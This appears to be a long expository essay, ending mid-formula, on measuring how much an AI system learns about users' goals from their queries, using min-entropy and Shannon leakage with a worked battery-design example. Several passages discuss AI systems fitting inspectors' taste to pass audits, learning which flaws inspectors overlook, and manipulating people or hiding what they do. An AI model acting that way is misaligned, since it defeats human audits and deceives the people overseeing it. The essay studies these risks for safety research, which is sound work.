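# Defining Human Goals as the Secret in Information-Leakage Analysis

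## What a leakage analysis needs, and why it is wanted for human goals

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures, usually in bits, how much an observer learns about a secret by watching a system that handles it. The standard cases are passwords, ballots and medical records, where everybody agrees on what the secret is. Some AI safety researchers have reason to want the same kind of measurement for a less usual secret, which is what people are trying to achieve when they ask an AI system a question. The observer is then the AI system.

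Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that designs materials. Its builders want it to learn chemistry and physics but nothing about people, so they train it on data about crystals and exclude human writing. People still choose what to ask it, and their requests depend on their goals. An engineer who needs to power a drone asks for a light battery, while one who needs to store power for a town asks for a cheap one. How much can the system learn from these requests about what people want?

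Existing materials-design systems take in a good deal of information about human goals. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026), a review of the field, describes "inverse design", in which a program starts from the properties somebody wants and works back to structures that might have them. One of its examples is MatterGen, a generative model for inorganic materials. A query to such a program already describes what somebody wants, but only as physical properties. Newer systems take in fuller descriptions. *LapidaryEngine* (2026) presents a crystal generator whose users describe a material in ordinary language and then correct the result in conversation. One such exchange begins with a request for an insulator with a large bandgap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current). In *Crystal-structure design by agentic AI in a language of motifs* (2026),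 the designer is a large language model that works from "a goal stated in words", and it had already learned a lot about people before its first query. A materials designer that knows nothing about people is, for now, mostly a proposal.

### The case for keeping a system ignorant of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for more practical work on approaches to AI safety that do not use human models. By a "human model" they meant any model of what people prefer or how people judge, whether the system learns it from their statements, their behaviour or their approval. Most approaches to AI safety depend on one. Two of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for wanting alternatives are about information.

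One reason for wanting such an analysis concerns audits. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an advanced AI system that designs the transit network for a new city. The engineers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible, so they must decide whether to use it for the real city. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design, because the system could not have aimed at looking good. If it does have such a model, some of the good appearance may come from fitting the inspectors' taste, and the inspectors have only their own taste to check it with. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, which makes a rising score weaker evidence that the student understands the subject. In their terms, a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and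 the human judgement that audits them, which makes the audit less independent.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that building a system without a human model does not remove the problem. Whether or not the system has one, engineers who reject odd designs, debug the system and try again are selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this outer pressure is weaker than optimisation inside the system, because it acts between versions of the system and much less often.

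The other reason is that a system's builders may make a mistake in the code even if the theory behind it is right. Kumar and Garrabrant would then like the mutual information between the system's knowledge and human preferences to be low, because the worst mistakes are only possible with that knowledge. Their toy example is a flipped sign in the objective, which makes a system pursue the opposite of its goal. This would make a puzzle solver useless, but it could be catastrophic in a system meant to pursue what people care about. A faulty system with a good model of human psychology could also manipulate people or hide what it is doing more easily, because it could work out which mistakes they make. And if a system accurately encodes human values and cares about satisfying them, outsiders can threaten those values.

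No experiment supports these arguments, and Kumar and Garrabrant said they did not mean them to be decisive. The audit argument seems the stronger of the two because it ties the amount of information directly to the value of a piece of evidence. Even there, some bits are more useful than others. A system trying to fool a transit inspector would benefit greatly from knowing which flaws inspectors overlook, but hardly at all from knowing that a customer builds drones.

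Near the end, Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". A transit network is plainly for human passengers, but a set of abstract puzzles also carries traces of whoever wrote it, especially if the writer tuned the puzzles to stand in for some human problem. Battery queries presumably fall somewhere between. Since some leakage is expected from any stream of tasks, the proposal requires measuring how much a given stream leaks, which Kumar and Garrabrant never do. They also use "mutual information" for more than one pair of things. In the argument about audits, the pair is outputs and auditors' judgement, and in the argument about bugs, it is knowledge and preferences. The leak through queries involves a third pair, the task and the motive behind it. Anyone calculating the leakage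 would first have to choose one of these pairs.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was sceptical of the approach. In 2021 he considered a version of it meant for an AI system that might learn to answer questions by predicting what a human would say, when its trainers want it to report honestly what it knows. A system that knew too little about humans to make that prediction might answer honestly instead. Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable, since things that people have made show how people think. He allowed that moderate amounts might do no harm, but said the situation would make him uncomfortable. His broader complaint was that this is security through obscurity, a defence that works only as long as the attacker doesn't know how things are set up. The facts to be hidden are fixed, while the AI systems that must not learn them become more capable every year. He preferred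 methods that would still work if the AI had an excellent model of humans, though he granted that hiding information does defeat the specific arguments he had given for thinking the problem hard.

Christiano's worry is a good reason not to rest a safety case on low leakage alone. But leakage is still worth measuring, because anyone who relies on obscurity, even as one defence among several, needs to know how quickly leakage weakens it.

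Developers have become better at keeping chosen facts out of models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a language model durably lacks a body of knowledge if its developers remove the relevant documents before training. The target was a stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. A list of forbidden terms flagged suspicious documents, which a small classifier then examined. This filtering took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such filtering effective against some undesired capabilities. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that it is hard to be sure every harmful document is gone from datasets of this size.

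None of this helps much with queries. A filter works on documents before training starts, but queries come afterwards, and a materials designer has to read them to do its job. There is also no obvious list of forbidden terms for human wants. A request for a light battery contains no suspicious word but still reveals something about the person who typed it.

### Secret, prior, channel, leakage

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, define a secret as something whose value the observer knows only as a probability distribution. This definition requires a set of possible values. X denotes the secret, and x denotes one of its finitely many values. The *prior*, p(x), is the probability that the secret has value x before the observer sees anything.

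The *channel* is a table with a row for every value of the secret and a column for every possible observation. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of observation y when the secret is x, so each row adds up to 1. In the usual applications, the channel is a program, such as a password checker or a voting protocol. When the secret is a human goal, the channel is a person who turns the goal into a query, and the AI system sees only the query. Security researchers normally assume that the observer, or "adversary", knows the whole table. This is a cautious assumption for a program whose code may be public, but a stronger one for people, because it assumes the AI system knows exactly how often each kind of customer asks each kind of question.

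With a prior and a channel, the observer can apply Bayes' rule. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each value once observation y has come in:

p(x | y) = p(x) · C(x, y) / p(y)

Here p(y) is the overall probability of the observation, which is the sum of p(x) · C(x, y) over all the values x.

How much did the observation help? One way to answer is to imagine an observer who gets a single guess at the secret. A sensible observer names the most probable value, so before any observation the chance of being right is

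V(X) = the largest p(x)

This is the *Bayes vulnerability*. After the observation, the observer names whichever value has the highest posterior. Averaged over all the observations that might come in, the chance of being right is

V(X | Y) = the sum, over every y, of the largest p(x) · C(x, y)

*Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance has grown:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ [ V(X | Y) / V(X) ]

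One bit means that the observation doubles the observer's chance of a correct guess.

The older way comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. Suppose the observer may ask yes-or-no questions about the secret, of the form "is it one of these?", and asks them as efficiently as possible. The number needed on average is, roughly, the Shannon entropy:

H(X) = − the sum, over every x, of p(x) · log₂ p(x)

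The same formula applied to a posterior gives the uncertainty that remains after one particular observation. Averaging that over the observations, each weighted by p(y), gives H(X | Y). *Shannon leakage*, also called mutual information, is the drop:

Shannon leakage = I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

This is the quantity that Kumar and Garrabrant name. The two measures can give very different results, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith showed with a pair of programs reproduced in Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025). The secret is a 64-bit number, with every value equally likely. An all-or-nothing program prints the entire number if its last three bits are zero and otherwise prints 1. A partial program always prints the last nine bits. By Shannon's measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 8.2 bits and the partial program 9, so the partial program looks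 slightly worse. But someone who sees the all-or-nothing program's output can name the whole secret about one time in eight, while someone who sees the partial program's output has a one in 2⁵⁵ chance. Min-entropy leakage is about 61 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 for the partial one, which is the right order for anyone worried about a lucky guess.

Both measures treat a guess as right or wrong, or a question as answered yes or no. An analyst can instead use a *gain function*, a table of rewards that might give half a point for guessing "car" when the truth is "drone".

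### Passwords and goals

*Modeling secrets* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) opens by asking what a secret really is. It gives a user's password, social security number and current location as examples that nobody would dispute. Somebody has already fixed the possible values for two of the three.

If a website accepts only passwords of exactly eight lower-case letters, there are 26⁸ possible passwords, about 209 billion, and a program can list them all. The secret in the Aarhus slides is a 32-bit integer, so its format also determines a complete list of 2³² distinct values. The format does not determine how likely each value is. Alvim and colleagues note that putting a thousand zeroes in front of every password makes it longer but not necessarily safer, because safety depends on how likely people are to choose each password. But an analyst of passwords starts with a complete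 list and only has to find the probabilities.

Nobody has listed the goals a person might have in asking about batteries, and no format exists for them. The engineer who wants a light battery wants a drone to fly longer, perhaps to survey a farm, and perhaps wants the farm contract to keep a small company in business. Any of these goals could be the value of the secret. To use the formulas, an analyst has to choose which goals count as possible values, and the observer's chance of guessing right depends on that choice.

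### The battery example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the formulas work. An AI system designs batteries for users who each have one of four goals, building grid storage, a car, a drone or a medical implant. Each user sends one of three queries, asking for the cheapest battery per kilowatt-hour, the lightest per kilowatt-hour, or the one with the longest life at 37 °C (body temperature). The channel is as follows.

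| Goal | "cheapest per kWh" | "lightest per kWh" | "longest life at 37 °C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid storage | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Car | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Drone | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Medical implant | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Of the people building a car, 40% ask for the cheapest battery, 50% for the lightest and 10% for the longest-lived. Nobody who wants a battery for an implant asks for the cheapest.

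If the four goals are equally likely, each has a prior of 0.25. Before any query, the AI system can then do no better than pick a goal at random, so V(X) is also 0.25.

The next step is to multiply every entry by 0.25. In the "cheapest" column this gives 0.2 for grid storage, 0.1 for the car, 0.025 for the drone and 0 for the implant, so the largest product is 0.2. The largest product is also 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in the "lightest" column, for the drone, and in the "longest life" column, for the implant. The three maxima add up to 0.60, which is V(X | Y). One query has raised the chance of a correct guess from 0.25 to 0.60, a factor of 2.4, so the min-entropy leakage is log₂ 2.4 ≈ 1.26 bits.

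That figure comes from the obvious guesses: grid storage for "cheapest", drone for "lightest" and implant for "longest life". The AI system never guesses "car", so it is wrong about every user who is building one. With only three possible queries, it can make at most three different guesses. For four equally likely goals, this limits the leakage to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, however revealing the queries are.

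The Shannon figure depends on the whole posterior, not only its largest entry. Adding up the products in each column gives the overall probability of that query, and dividing each product by its column's total gives the posteriors.

| | "cheapest per kWh" | "lightest per kWh" | "longest life at 37 °C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the query | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.275 |
| Posterior: grid storage | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
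| Posterior: car | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Posterior: drone | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Posterior: medical implant | 0 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Remaining uncertainty (bits) | 1.24 | 1.65 | 1.28 |

Four equally likely goals start with an uncertainty of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.325 × 1.24 + 0.400 × 1.65 + 0.275 × 1.28, or 1.41 bits. The Shannon leakage is the difference, 0.59 bits.

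The same query from the same people leaks 1.26 bits by one measure and 0.59 bits by the Shannon measure, so a report that gives "bits" without naming the measure is hard to use. A designer who fears that the system will act on its single best guess should look at the first figure, since that guess is now more than twice as likely to be right. By the Shannon measure, the query has removed less than a third of the system's uncertainty, because even a good guess leaves real doubt about the alternatives.

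Both figures are averages over the three queries, but a customer sends only one. A request for long life at 37 °C raises the chance of a correct guess to 0.73, a gain of 1.54 bits, while a request for the lightest battery raises it to 0.50, a gain of exactly 1 bit. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, call the average the static perspective and the single case the dynamic one. The average suits a designer deciding whether to use a system at all, and the single case suits a monitor that may cut off a session.

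Leakage measured for a single case can be negative even when the observer has learned something. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a secret that has three values, of probability 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. If an observation rules out the likely value, two equally likely values remain, so the Shannon uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits to 1 and the leakage is −0.33. They attribute this to using one distribution both to guide the observer's guess and as the standard for scoring it, and their own measure separates the two. In the battery example with equal priors, the leakage cannot be negative because the uncertainty starts at its maximum, but it could be if nearly every customer were building grid storage.

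The arithmetic in the example takes a page and is easier than the choices that come before it. The analyst must first decide what varies. Here it is the goal, which changes from one customer to the next. A person's lasting values would be a different secret, and so would the general facts about what humans are like, though Christiano doubted that those facts could be a random variable, because there is only one humanity to observe. The analyst must also list the possible goals and decide how finely to divide them. The list in the example has no place for a student with an electric bicycle or a competitor who is only testing the system, and its entry "car" covers both taxis and racing cars, whose builders are unlikely to ask for the same battery. The priors are equal because equal numbers are the easiest to work with, not because a survey of customers supports them. (A measure called maximal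 leakage lets the analyst avoid committing to a prior, but it gives a worst-case answer.) The rows also contain assumptions about how people behave. For example, the 0.8 in the top left corner assumes that four out of five people who want grid storage will ask for the cheapest battery.

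## In what sense a human goal is random

The goal in the battery example changes from one customer to the next, but Kumar and Garrabrant worried mostly about what an AI system might learn about people in general, such as how they judge a design. Those facts stay the same no matter which customer sends the query, so it isn't obvious that a quantity defined for random variables applies to them.

### The objection that there is only one humanity

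The problem came up in the comments on a sceptical post by Christiano (2021), *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. One reader pointed to designs in which an AI system forgets a chosen fact no matter how often people tell it. A reply raised the problem as an objection. Christiano probably wrote the reply, since its last lines match the post's position.

1. To keep a fact X out of an AI system, engineers train the system against a second program that tries to read X from its internal states. They want this second program, here called the extractor, to fail.
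2. The extractor's success or failure is informative only if the extractor has no other way of knowing X.
3. Mutual information meets this condition formally, because X is a random variable that the extractor does not observe directly.
4. To treat "what humans are like" in the same way, the engineers would have to run the whole training process many times, in worlds where humans are different.
5. They can't, so the straightforward use of mutual information is not available.

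A password illustrates the requirement in step 4. Engineers can draw a new random password for every training run and check whether the extractor outputs the right one. If it is right more often than chance, the password must have reached it through the AI system. Normal human body temperature, by contrast, is about 37 °C in every run, so an extractor that always prints "37" will be right even if the AI system attached to it has never encountered a fact about people.

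If X has only one possible value, its entropy H(X) is 0 and its Bayes vulnerability V(X) is 1 before the system observes anything. Leakage is then zero by both measures, whatever the system observes. This result is strange, because a system could learn a great deal of psychology from textbooks and the formulas would still give zero bits of leakage about psychology.

The reply considers training the extractor to answer questions about humans, but the extractor might then learn the answers itself. Engineers could prevent this by giving it little time or computing power, but a weak extractor may miss facts that the AI system holds in a hard-to-read form.

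Step 4 seems right about measuring mutual information but too strong as a claim about defining it. Estimating mutual information from samples requires samples in which X differs, but the definition requires only a probability distribution over values of X. People routinely assign probabilities to unrepeatable things. The number of bits then depends on what those probabilities represent.

### Frequencies, and two kinds of uncertainty

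The simplest interpretation of the prior probabilities is as frequencies. A prior of 0.25 for "drone" then means that a quarter of the customers are building drones. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions (extended version)* (Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks, 2017) describes an attacker who does this with passwords. The attacker obtains a large collection of passwords without the users' names and takes each password's share of the collection as its prior probability.

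On this reading, one bit of min-entropy leakage means that, over a long run of customers, the observer guesses right twice as often after seeing the queries. An outsider can check this by asking 1,000 customers what they are building, hiding their answers from the AI system, and counting its correct guesses. In the battery example, it should get about 250 right without the queries and about 600 with them. In most such trials, chance would move the second count by at most about 30 either way, so the measured leakage would fall between about 1.19 and 1.33 bits, compared with a true value of 1.26. The check assumes that customers report their goals correctly.

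Human body temperature is a fixed fact, so frequencies don't help, but an analyst can still use probabilities to express real or pretended uncertainty about it. Suppose the analyst imagines sixteen equally likely humanities, with body temperatures from 30 °C to 45 °C in whole degrees. Suppose also that every request for implant batteries includes the true temperature and that the reader knows what the number refers to. The first such request cuts sixteen possibilities to one, so it leaks 4 bits. If the analyst had imagined only four equally likely humanities, with temperatures from 36 °C to 39 °C, the same request would leak 2 bits.

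A leaked bit now means that somebody who started with the analyst's probabilities would end up one bit less uncertain. Nobody can check the probability of one in sixteen the way they can check the arithmetic or measure a temperature, because there is only one humanity and so no set of cases to count. The closest thing to a test is to collect hundreds of the analyst's judgements about unrelated facts and see whether the things given a probability of one in sixteen turn out true about that often. This would test the analyst's judgement in general but would not confirm the particular figure.

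The design that the first commenter linked to, in a rough draft on the forum LessWrong called *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, depends on this kind of probability. It starts from a set of possible worlds with a prior over them. A secret is any feature that differs between the worlds. The AI system may act only in ways that carry no information about that feature, so someone who shares its prior and watches everything it does never learns the secret. The draft's formula sets a different condition from its text, requiring equal expected utility for every value of the secret. The draft suggests making the secret an understanding of human psychology, which would give "an AI that can't brainwash people". No training run has to be repeated, because the alternative versions of humanity exist only in the prior.

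But the imagined worlds then determine what counts as a leak. In the draft's example, a system must not reveal the design of a superweapon. If most of the worlds in the prior are flat, with different physics and a different weapon, the system can't show any knowledge of ordinary physics, because that would reveal that the world isn't flat and narrow down the possible weapon designs. Similarly, if most of the imagined versions of humanity had no use for electricity, any request for a battery would reveal a good deal about human nature.

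The draft's remedy is to generate the secret from a quantum random number, with all values equally likely. This works for a password but can't work for human psychology, which nobody can choose at random.

The probabilities can also describe the observer's beliefs, which is how security researchers usually treat them. *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, by Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, starts from the adversary's initial uncertainty. The prior is then the set of probabilities the AI system assigns before the query arrives. A system trained only on crystals might assign equal probability to all sixteen temperatures, and the implant request would then give it 4 bits of information. A language model that assigns 37 °C a probability of 0.999 before the query would gain about a thousandth of a bit from the same request.

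This can be checked without a second humanity, at least if the system's probabilities can be read. Take the probability that it gives to the true answer before and after the queries, and compute

gain = log₂ [ probability of the truth afterwards / probability of the truth before ]

If the system's probability for the true answer, 37 °C, rises from 1/16 to 1/2, the gain is 3 bits. If it falls from 1/16 to 1/64, the queries have misled the system and the gain is −2 bits. Shannon leakage is the average of this gain over all the secrets and observations that might have occurred, provided the system's probabilities are correct. The average therefore depends on other ways humanity could have been, but a single gain can be calculated from just the true answer's probabilities before and after the queries.

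Although training can't be rerun with different humans, engineers could train one copy of a materials designer with its customers' queries and another without them, then ask both the same questions about people. The difference between their answers would measure the effect of the queries, but only for the questions asked. The objection in the reply about a weak extractor also still applies, because a system may hold knowledge that its answers don't show. Even so, this seems the best use of the word "leakage" for facts about humankind. For customers' goals, an analyst has frequencies and should use them.

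### The unit of sampling

An analyst who talks about frequencies has to say what is being counted. Suppose the battery service keeps a log for a year. The numbers below are invented.

| Unit | What differs between draws | Draws in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The immediate aim of one request | 60,000 |
| Session | The task somebody sat down to do | 15,000 |
| Project | The product, such as a drone | 2,400 |
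| Person | The customer's lasting concerns | 800 |
| Institution | The employer's business or mission | 40 |
| Humankind | What people in general want and how they think | 1 |

The longer a goal lasts, the fewer draws the log contains. If the system correctly guesses the purpose of 60% of the 2,400 projects, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. At the same success rate for 40 institutions, it is about 15 points. Using all 60,000 queries does not narrow either margin much, because the 25 queries in an average project share one purpose. An analyst who treats them as 25 separate draws will greatly overstate the precision of the result.

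The prior also depends on whether the unit is a customer or a query. Suppose equal numbers of customers have each of the four battery goals, but drone builders send ten queries each and everyone else sends two. Drone builders then make up 25% of customers but send 62.5% of queries. The prior for a system that sees a stream of unlabelled queries is 62.5%, but a customer who wants to know how exposed customers are on average should use 25%.

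The last row repeats the objection. A service with a million customers would have a lot of information about human beings, but all its customers would come from the same humanity. Similarly, tossing one coin a thousand times gives a good estimate of that coin's bias but doesn't show how bias varies among coins. An analyst could treat each country or century as a separate draw, but the secret would then be something that differs between countries or centuries, and whatever all people have in common would still have only one value.

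"What humans are like" and "what these users want" are therefore different secrets. Kumar and Garrabrant also distinguished what people would want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval or what looks good at a glance. They grouped human models with the procedures. Their distinction is separate from the one between humans in general and particular users, because an AI system can model the approval of people in general or of one particular inspector.

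A model trained on human text has much of the general knowledge about people before any query arrives. Christiano expected the things people make to leak such information, and text leaks an especially large amount. A model learns from text by predicting what somebody wrote next, and it predicts better if it picks up that buyers complain about price, that patients fear surgery, and that a body is at 37 °C. The text does not contain the plans of an engineer who will log in next Tuesday, so most of what the queries can add concerns particular users. They add almost nothing about human nature, but this does not help somebody who wanted to keep that information from the model, because the model already learned it in training.

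The general knowledge also makes each query more revealing. A reader who knows that implants sit at body temperature can guess "implant" from "longest life at 37 °C", but a system trained only on crystals has no basis for that guess. The usual assumption that the observer knows the whole channel therefore credits the crystal system with some of the knowledge of people that its builders tried to withhold. The 1.26 bits in the battery example is the most that any observer could gain on average, starting from a random guess. An observer that didn't know the channel would gain less, at least until it had worked out how people ask.

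### Strategies and environments

Frequencies across a population can hide whether each person's choices are steady or changeable. Alvim and colleagues address this with two levels of probability. A *strategy* is one person's own distribution over secrets. An *environment* is a distribution over strategies, which gives the probability that the user follows each one. Their example is a user born in 1983 who likes passwords containing "1983". An attacker who knows this guesses the current password sooner, and also the next one after the user changes it.

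Their smallest example has two possible secrets and three strategies. In terms of battery customers, let the two secrets be "car" and "drone".

| | Always car | Always drone | Either, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "car" | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance of "drone" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Share of customers, settled population | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of customers, switching population | 0 | 0 | 1 |

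In the settled population, half the customers build only cars and the other half build only drones. In the switching population, every customer picks one or the other afresh each time. If the analyst averages over customers, both populations have a prior of one half for each goal, so V(X) is 1/2 in both.

Now let the observer learn which strategy the customer uses. The chance of a correct guess, which Alvim and colleagues call the *environmental vulnerability*, is the Bayes vulnerability of each strategy weighted by its share:

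settled: 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1 = 1

switching: 1 · 1/2 = 1/2

An observer who knows the customer's strategy is always right if the customer is settled, but does no better than a coin toss if the customer switches. The ordinary prior does not show this difference.

They call the protection in the settled population *security by aggregation*. Each customer is predictable and hidden only among the others, so an account name that links their queries may be enough to expose them. The switching population has *security by strategy*, because its customers remain unpredictable even to someone who knows exactly how they choose. Dividing the ordinary vulnerability by the environmental one shows how much the protection depends on the crowd. The ratio is 1/2 for the settled customers and 1 for the switching ones, where 1 means that learning a customer's strategy would not improve the guess.

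An AI system would have to learn the strategy from queries, and the channel in the battery example shows roughly how quickly it could. If "car" and "drone" are equally likely, one query gives the system a 0.65 chance of guessing the goal correctly. If the customer is settled, the system can link queries from one account, and each query depends only on the goal, the chance rises to 0.73 after two queries and 0.76 after three, and it approaches 1 as more arrive. For a switching customer, who has a new goal for every query, the chance of guessing the latest goal stays at 0.65 however long the log is.

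Whether two kinds of people count as different depends on what the observer wants to do with the guess. Alvim and colleagues show that it is therefore misleading to treat the strategies themselves as the secret and ask how well the observer can name the right one. Suppose half the customers always build cars and the other half build cars nine times out of ten and drones otherwise. The observer has only an even chance of naming a customer's strategy, but guessing "car" every time is right 95% of the time, and knowing the strategy would not raise that. If a correct guess of "drone" were worth 9.5 times as much as a correct guess of "car", knowing the strategy would help, but only slightly, since the observer's expected gain without it would be 38/39 of the gain with it.

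Observers often learn only what group a person belongs to. Alvim and colleagues tested this case on passwords from the gaming site RockYou. They kept the roughly 350,000 that contained a likely birth year, treated each as the fixed choice of a separate user, and took the year as the user's year of birth. An attacker with one guess succeeds about once in 3,800 tries, or about once in 174 if they know the birth year, a gain of 4.45 bits. Much of this gain comes from the method, since the researchers selected passwords that contain a year and then read the user's age from it. They also assigned genders at random and found, as expected, that knowing the gender gained almost nothing. For the battery service, the equivalent of a birth year would be the customer's employer.

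### Why two levels are enough

Customers belong to institutions, and institutions to countries. The observer may be unsure about all of these and about the kind of population it faces. Alvim and colleagues prove that, even with these layers of uncertainty, a distribution over distributions is enough to measure the vulnerability of the secret. A country, an institution and a person can be combined into one label. Each label has a distribution over goals, which is a strategy, and the probabilities of the labels form an environment.

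Take an observer who gives equal probability to the settled and the switching populations. Merging the levels gives one environment: a quarter of its customers always build cars, a quarter always build drones, and half pick at random. If the observer learns the customer's strategy, the chance of a correct guess is

1/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4

The same number comes from averaging the two separate results, 1 and 1/2.

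An analyst can use this to include uncertainty about human nature without new mathematics, by making each possible humanity part of the label. But the theorem does not supply the probabilities. The shares of car builders and drone builders could come from a survey, while the equal weights on the two populations express somebody's uncertainty. Once these are multiplied together, a reader can't tell from the 3/4 which part came from counting, so an analyst who reports such a figure should also give the result for each population.

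### Goals that change under observation

Real customers finish one project and start another, often in some order, so their goals are neither perfectly settled nor perfectly random. Mardziel and colleagues studied secrets of this kind with simulations in which police look for a drug dealer's stash in one of eight places. The police watch one place at a time and eventually raid one.

If the stash stays in one place, each observation improves the observers' chances of finding it. If it moves to a random place every four steps, their chances rise between moves and fall after each one, because the move restores their uncertainty. A customer would be protected in the same way if their new goals were unrelated to their old ones.

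The protection is weaker against an observer who can choose when to act. Suppose the police have ruled out three places by step 3, which leaves a 1/5 chance of a successful raid. The stash will move at step 4. It seems sensible to raid before then, but if they can wait until step 5 they will have watched one place since the move. With probability 1/8 they will have seen the stash there, and otherwise they can guess among the other seven. Their chance is then

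1/8 · 1 + 7/8 · 1/7 = 1/4

which is better than 1/5. Mardziel and colleagues prove that more time never hurts an observer who is free to pick the moment, as long as the reward for a correct guess does not depend on the deadline. An AI system that acts on a customer's goal only when it feels sure of it would be an observer of this kind, so a low chance of a correct guess on any fixed day is not much reassurance.

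Change can even make the secret easier to learn. In another simulation, there are five buildings with 24 floors each. Each gang keeps to its own floor and moves its stash between the buildings in its own fixed order. About half the time, the police can see which building is active, but they never see which floor, and they need both for a raid. If the stash never moved, they would have at best a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the floor. When it moves, they can identify the gang from the order of the buildings, and so work out the floor. If the police never missed any activity, they would need four observations for a stash that moved at every step, compared with twenty for one that moved every fifth step.

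This happens only when the changes follow a pattern that the observer can learn. Mardziel and colleagues suspect, but had not proved, that the pattern must also be strongly linked to the secret. They distinguish four things an observer might want to learn: the current value, the value at some past date, the whole history, or the rule that produces the changes. For a log of human goals, these are four different secrets, and frequent change can protect the current value while exposing the rule.

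Suppose two firms each build cars, drones and grid storage, one at a time, and spend a third of their time on each. The first cycles from cars to drones to storage, and the second from cars to storage to drones. An observer who learns only a firm's current goal cannot tell which firm it is. Once the observer learns the next goal, they can identify the firm and predict every later goal. They wait at most a week for that second goal if the firm changes products every week, and up to a year if it changes every year.

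## Writing goals down as a set of values

Suppose the battery service uses the project as its unit, so the secret is the purpose of each of the 2,400 projects in its log. The formulas require a set of possible purposes, exactly one of which must be true of each project. An analyst could write such a set in at least four ways. The table shows them for a customer building a drone to find diseased crops.

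| Form | One value | Two goals are the same if | Size of the set | A correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | "Drone" | They have the same label | The number of labels | Names the label |
| Record with fields | Farming; growers; one season; find diseased crops | Every field agrees | The sizes of the fields multiplied together | Fills in every field, or the fields that matter |
| Reward function | A number for everything that could happen | The analyst puts them in one group, for example because they lead to the same behaviour | Infinite before grouping | Names the group |
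| Sentence | "I want to catch crop disease before it spreads" | A judge thinks they mean the same | No limit | A sentence that the judge accepts |

The battery example uses a list of labels. Anyone can check a guess against this list. The other forms record more about each customer, but they make it harder to tell whether a guess is right.

### One query, several goals

A list of labels works only if all the labels answer the same question. A list with both "drone" and "crop survey" fails because an engineer may be building a drone to survey crops, in which case both labels are correct.

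In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considers a man who moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. He is pumping water, replenishing a house's supply, and poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe asks whether each true description of this kind picks out a separate action and a separate intention. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* explains that repeatedly asking "Why?" puts many of the descriptions in order. The man moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is filling the supply. Each answer gives the end to which the previous one was a means.

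A true description of what someone does or asks for may not describe their goal. The encyclopedia's example is Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and in doing so unintentionally struck his father. Similarly, a customer who asks for a light battery may unknowingly be asking for one that only one factory can make.

For the battery service, each "Why?" defines a different random variable. One variable is the product, another is what the product is for, and another is what the customer's employer hopes to gain. The same query can reveal a lot about one of these and nothing about another. Suppose half of the drone builders want to deliver blood to hospitals, and that they ask the same questions as other drone builders. Let the second secret be whether the project has a medical end. All the implant projects do, and so do half the drone projects, so the prior is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Now a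 customer asks for the lightest battery. As before, this raises the chance of guessing the product from 0.25 to 0.50, a gain of 1 bit. But among the customers who send this query, the medical share is

(0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.375

which is the same as the prior. The query has revealed nothing about whether the end is medical.

Averaged over the three queries, the min-entropy leakage is 1.26 bits for the product and 0.31 bits for the medical end. The Shannon leakage is 0.59 and 0.28 bits, respectively. If an end affects the query only through the choice of product, its Shannon leakage cannot exceed the product's. A report of "the leakage about the goal of the query" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the goal is the product, the medical end it serves, or some further end.

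### Records, and what their parts are worth

An analyst who wants to keep several of these answers can record each one in its own field. With 10 domains, 5 beneficiaries, 4 time spans and 20 ends to choose from, there are 10 × 5 × 4 × 20 = 4,000 possible records. Many of these combinations make no sense, so the records are not equally likely, and their entropy is below the maximum of just under 12 bits.

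Two records are the same only if every field matches. This is a harsh standard for a guess, because an observer who gets the domain, the beneficiary and the end right but the time span wrong scores no better than one who gets everything wrong.

In 2014, Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider, in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, proposed a way to give credit for parts. They call any subset of the fields a *structure*, so a record with four fields has 16 structures, counting the empty one. A *worth assignment*, ω, gives each structure a number for what an observer would gain by learning its contents, or for the harm that would follow. The numbers cannot be negative, and adding a field to a structure cannot lower its worth. The observer then goes after the structure with the best product of probability and worth:

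W-vulnerability = the largest, over every structure f, of p(f) · ω(f)

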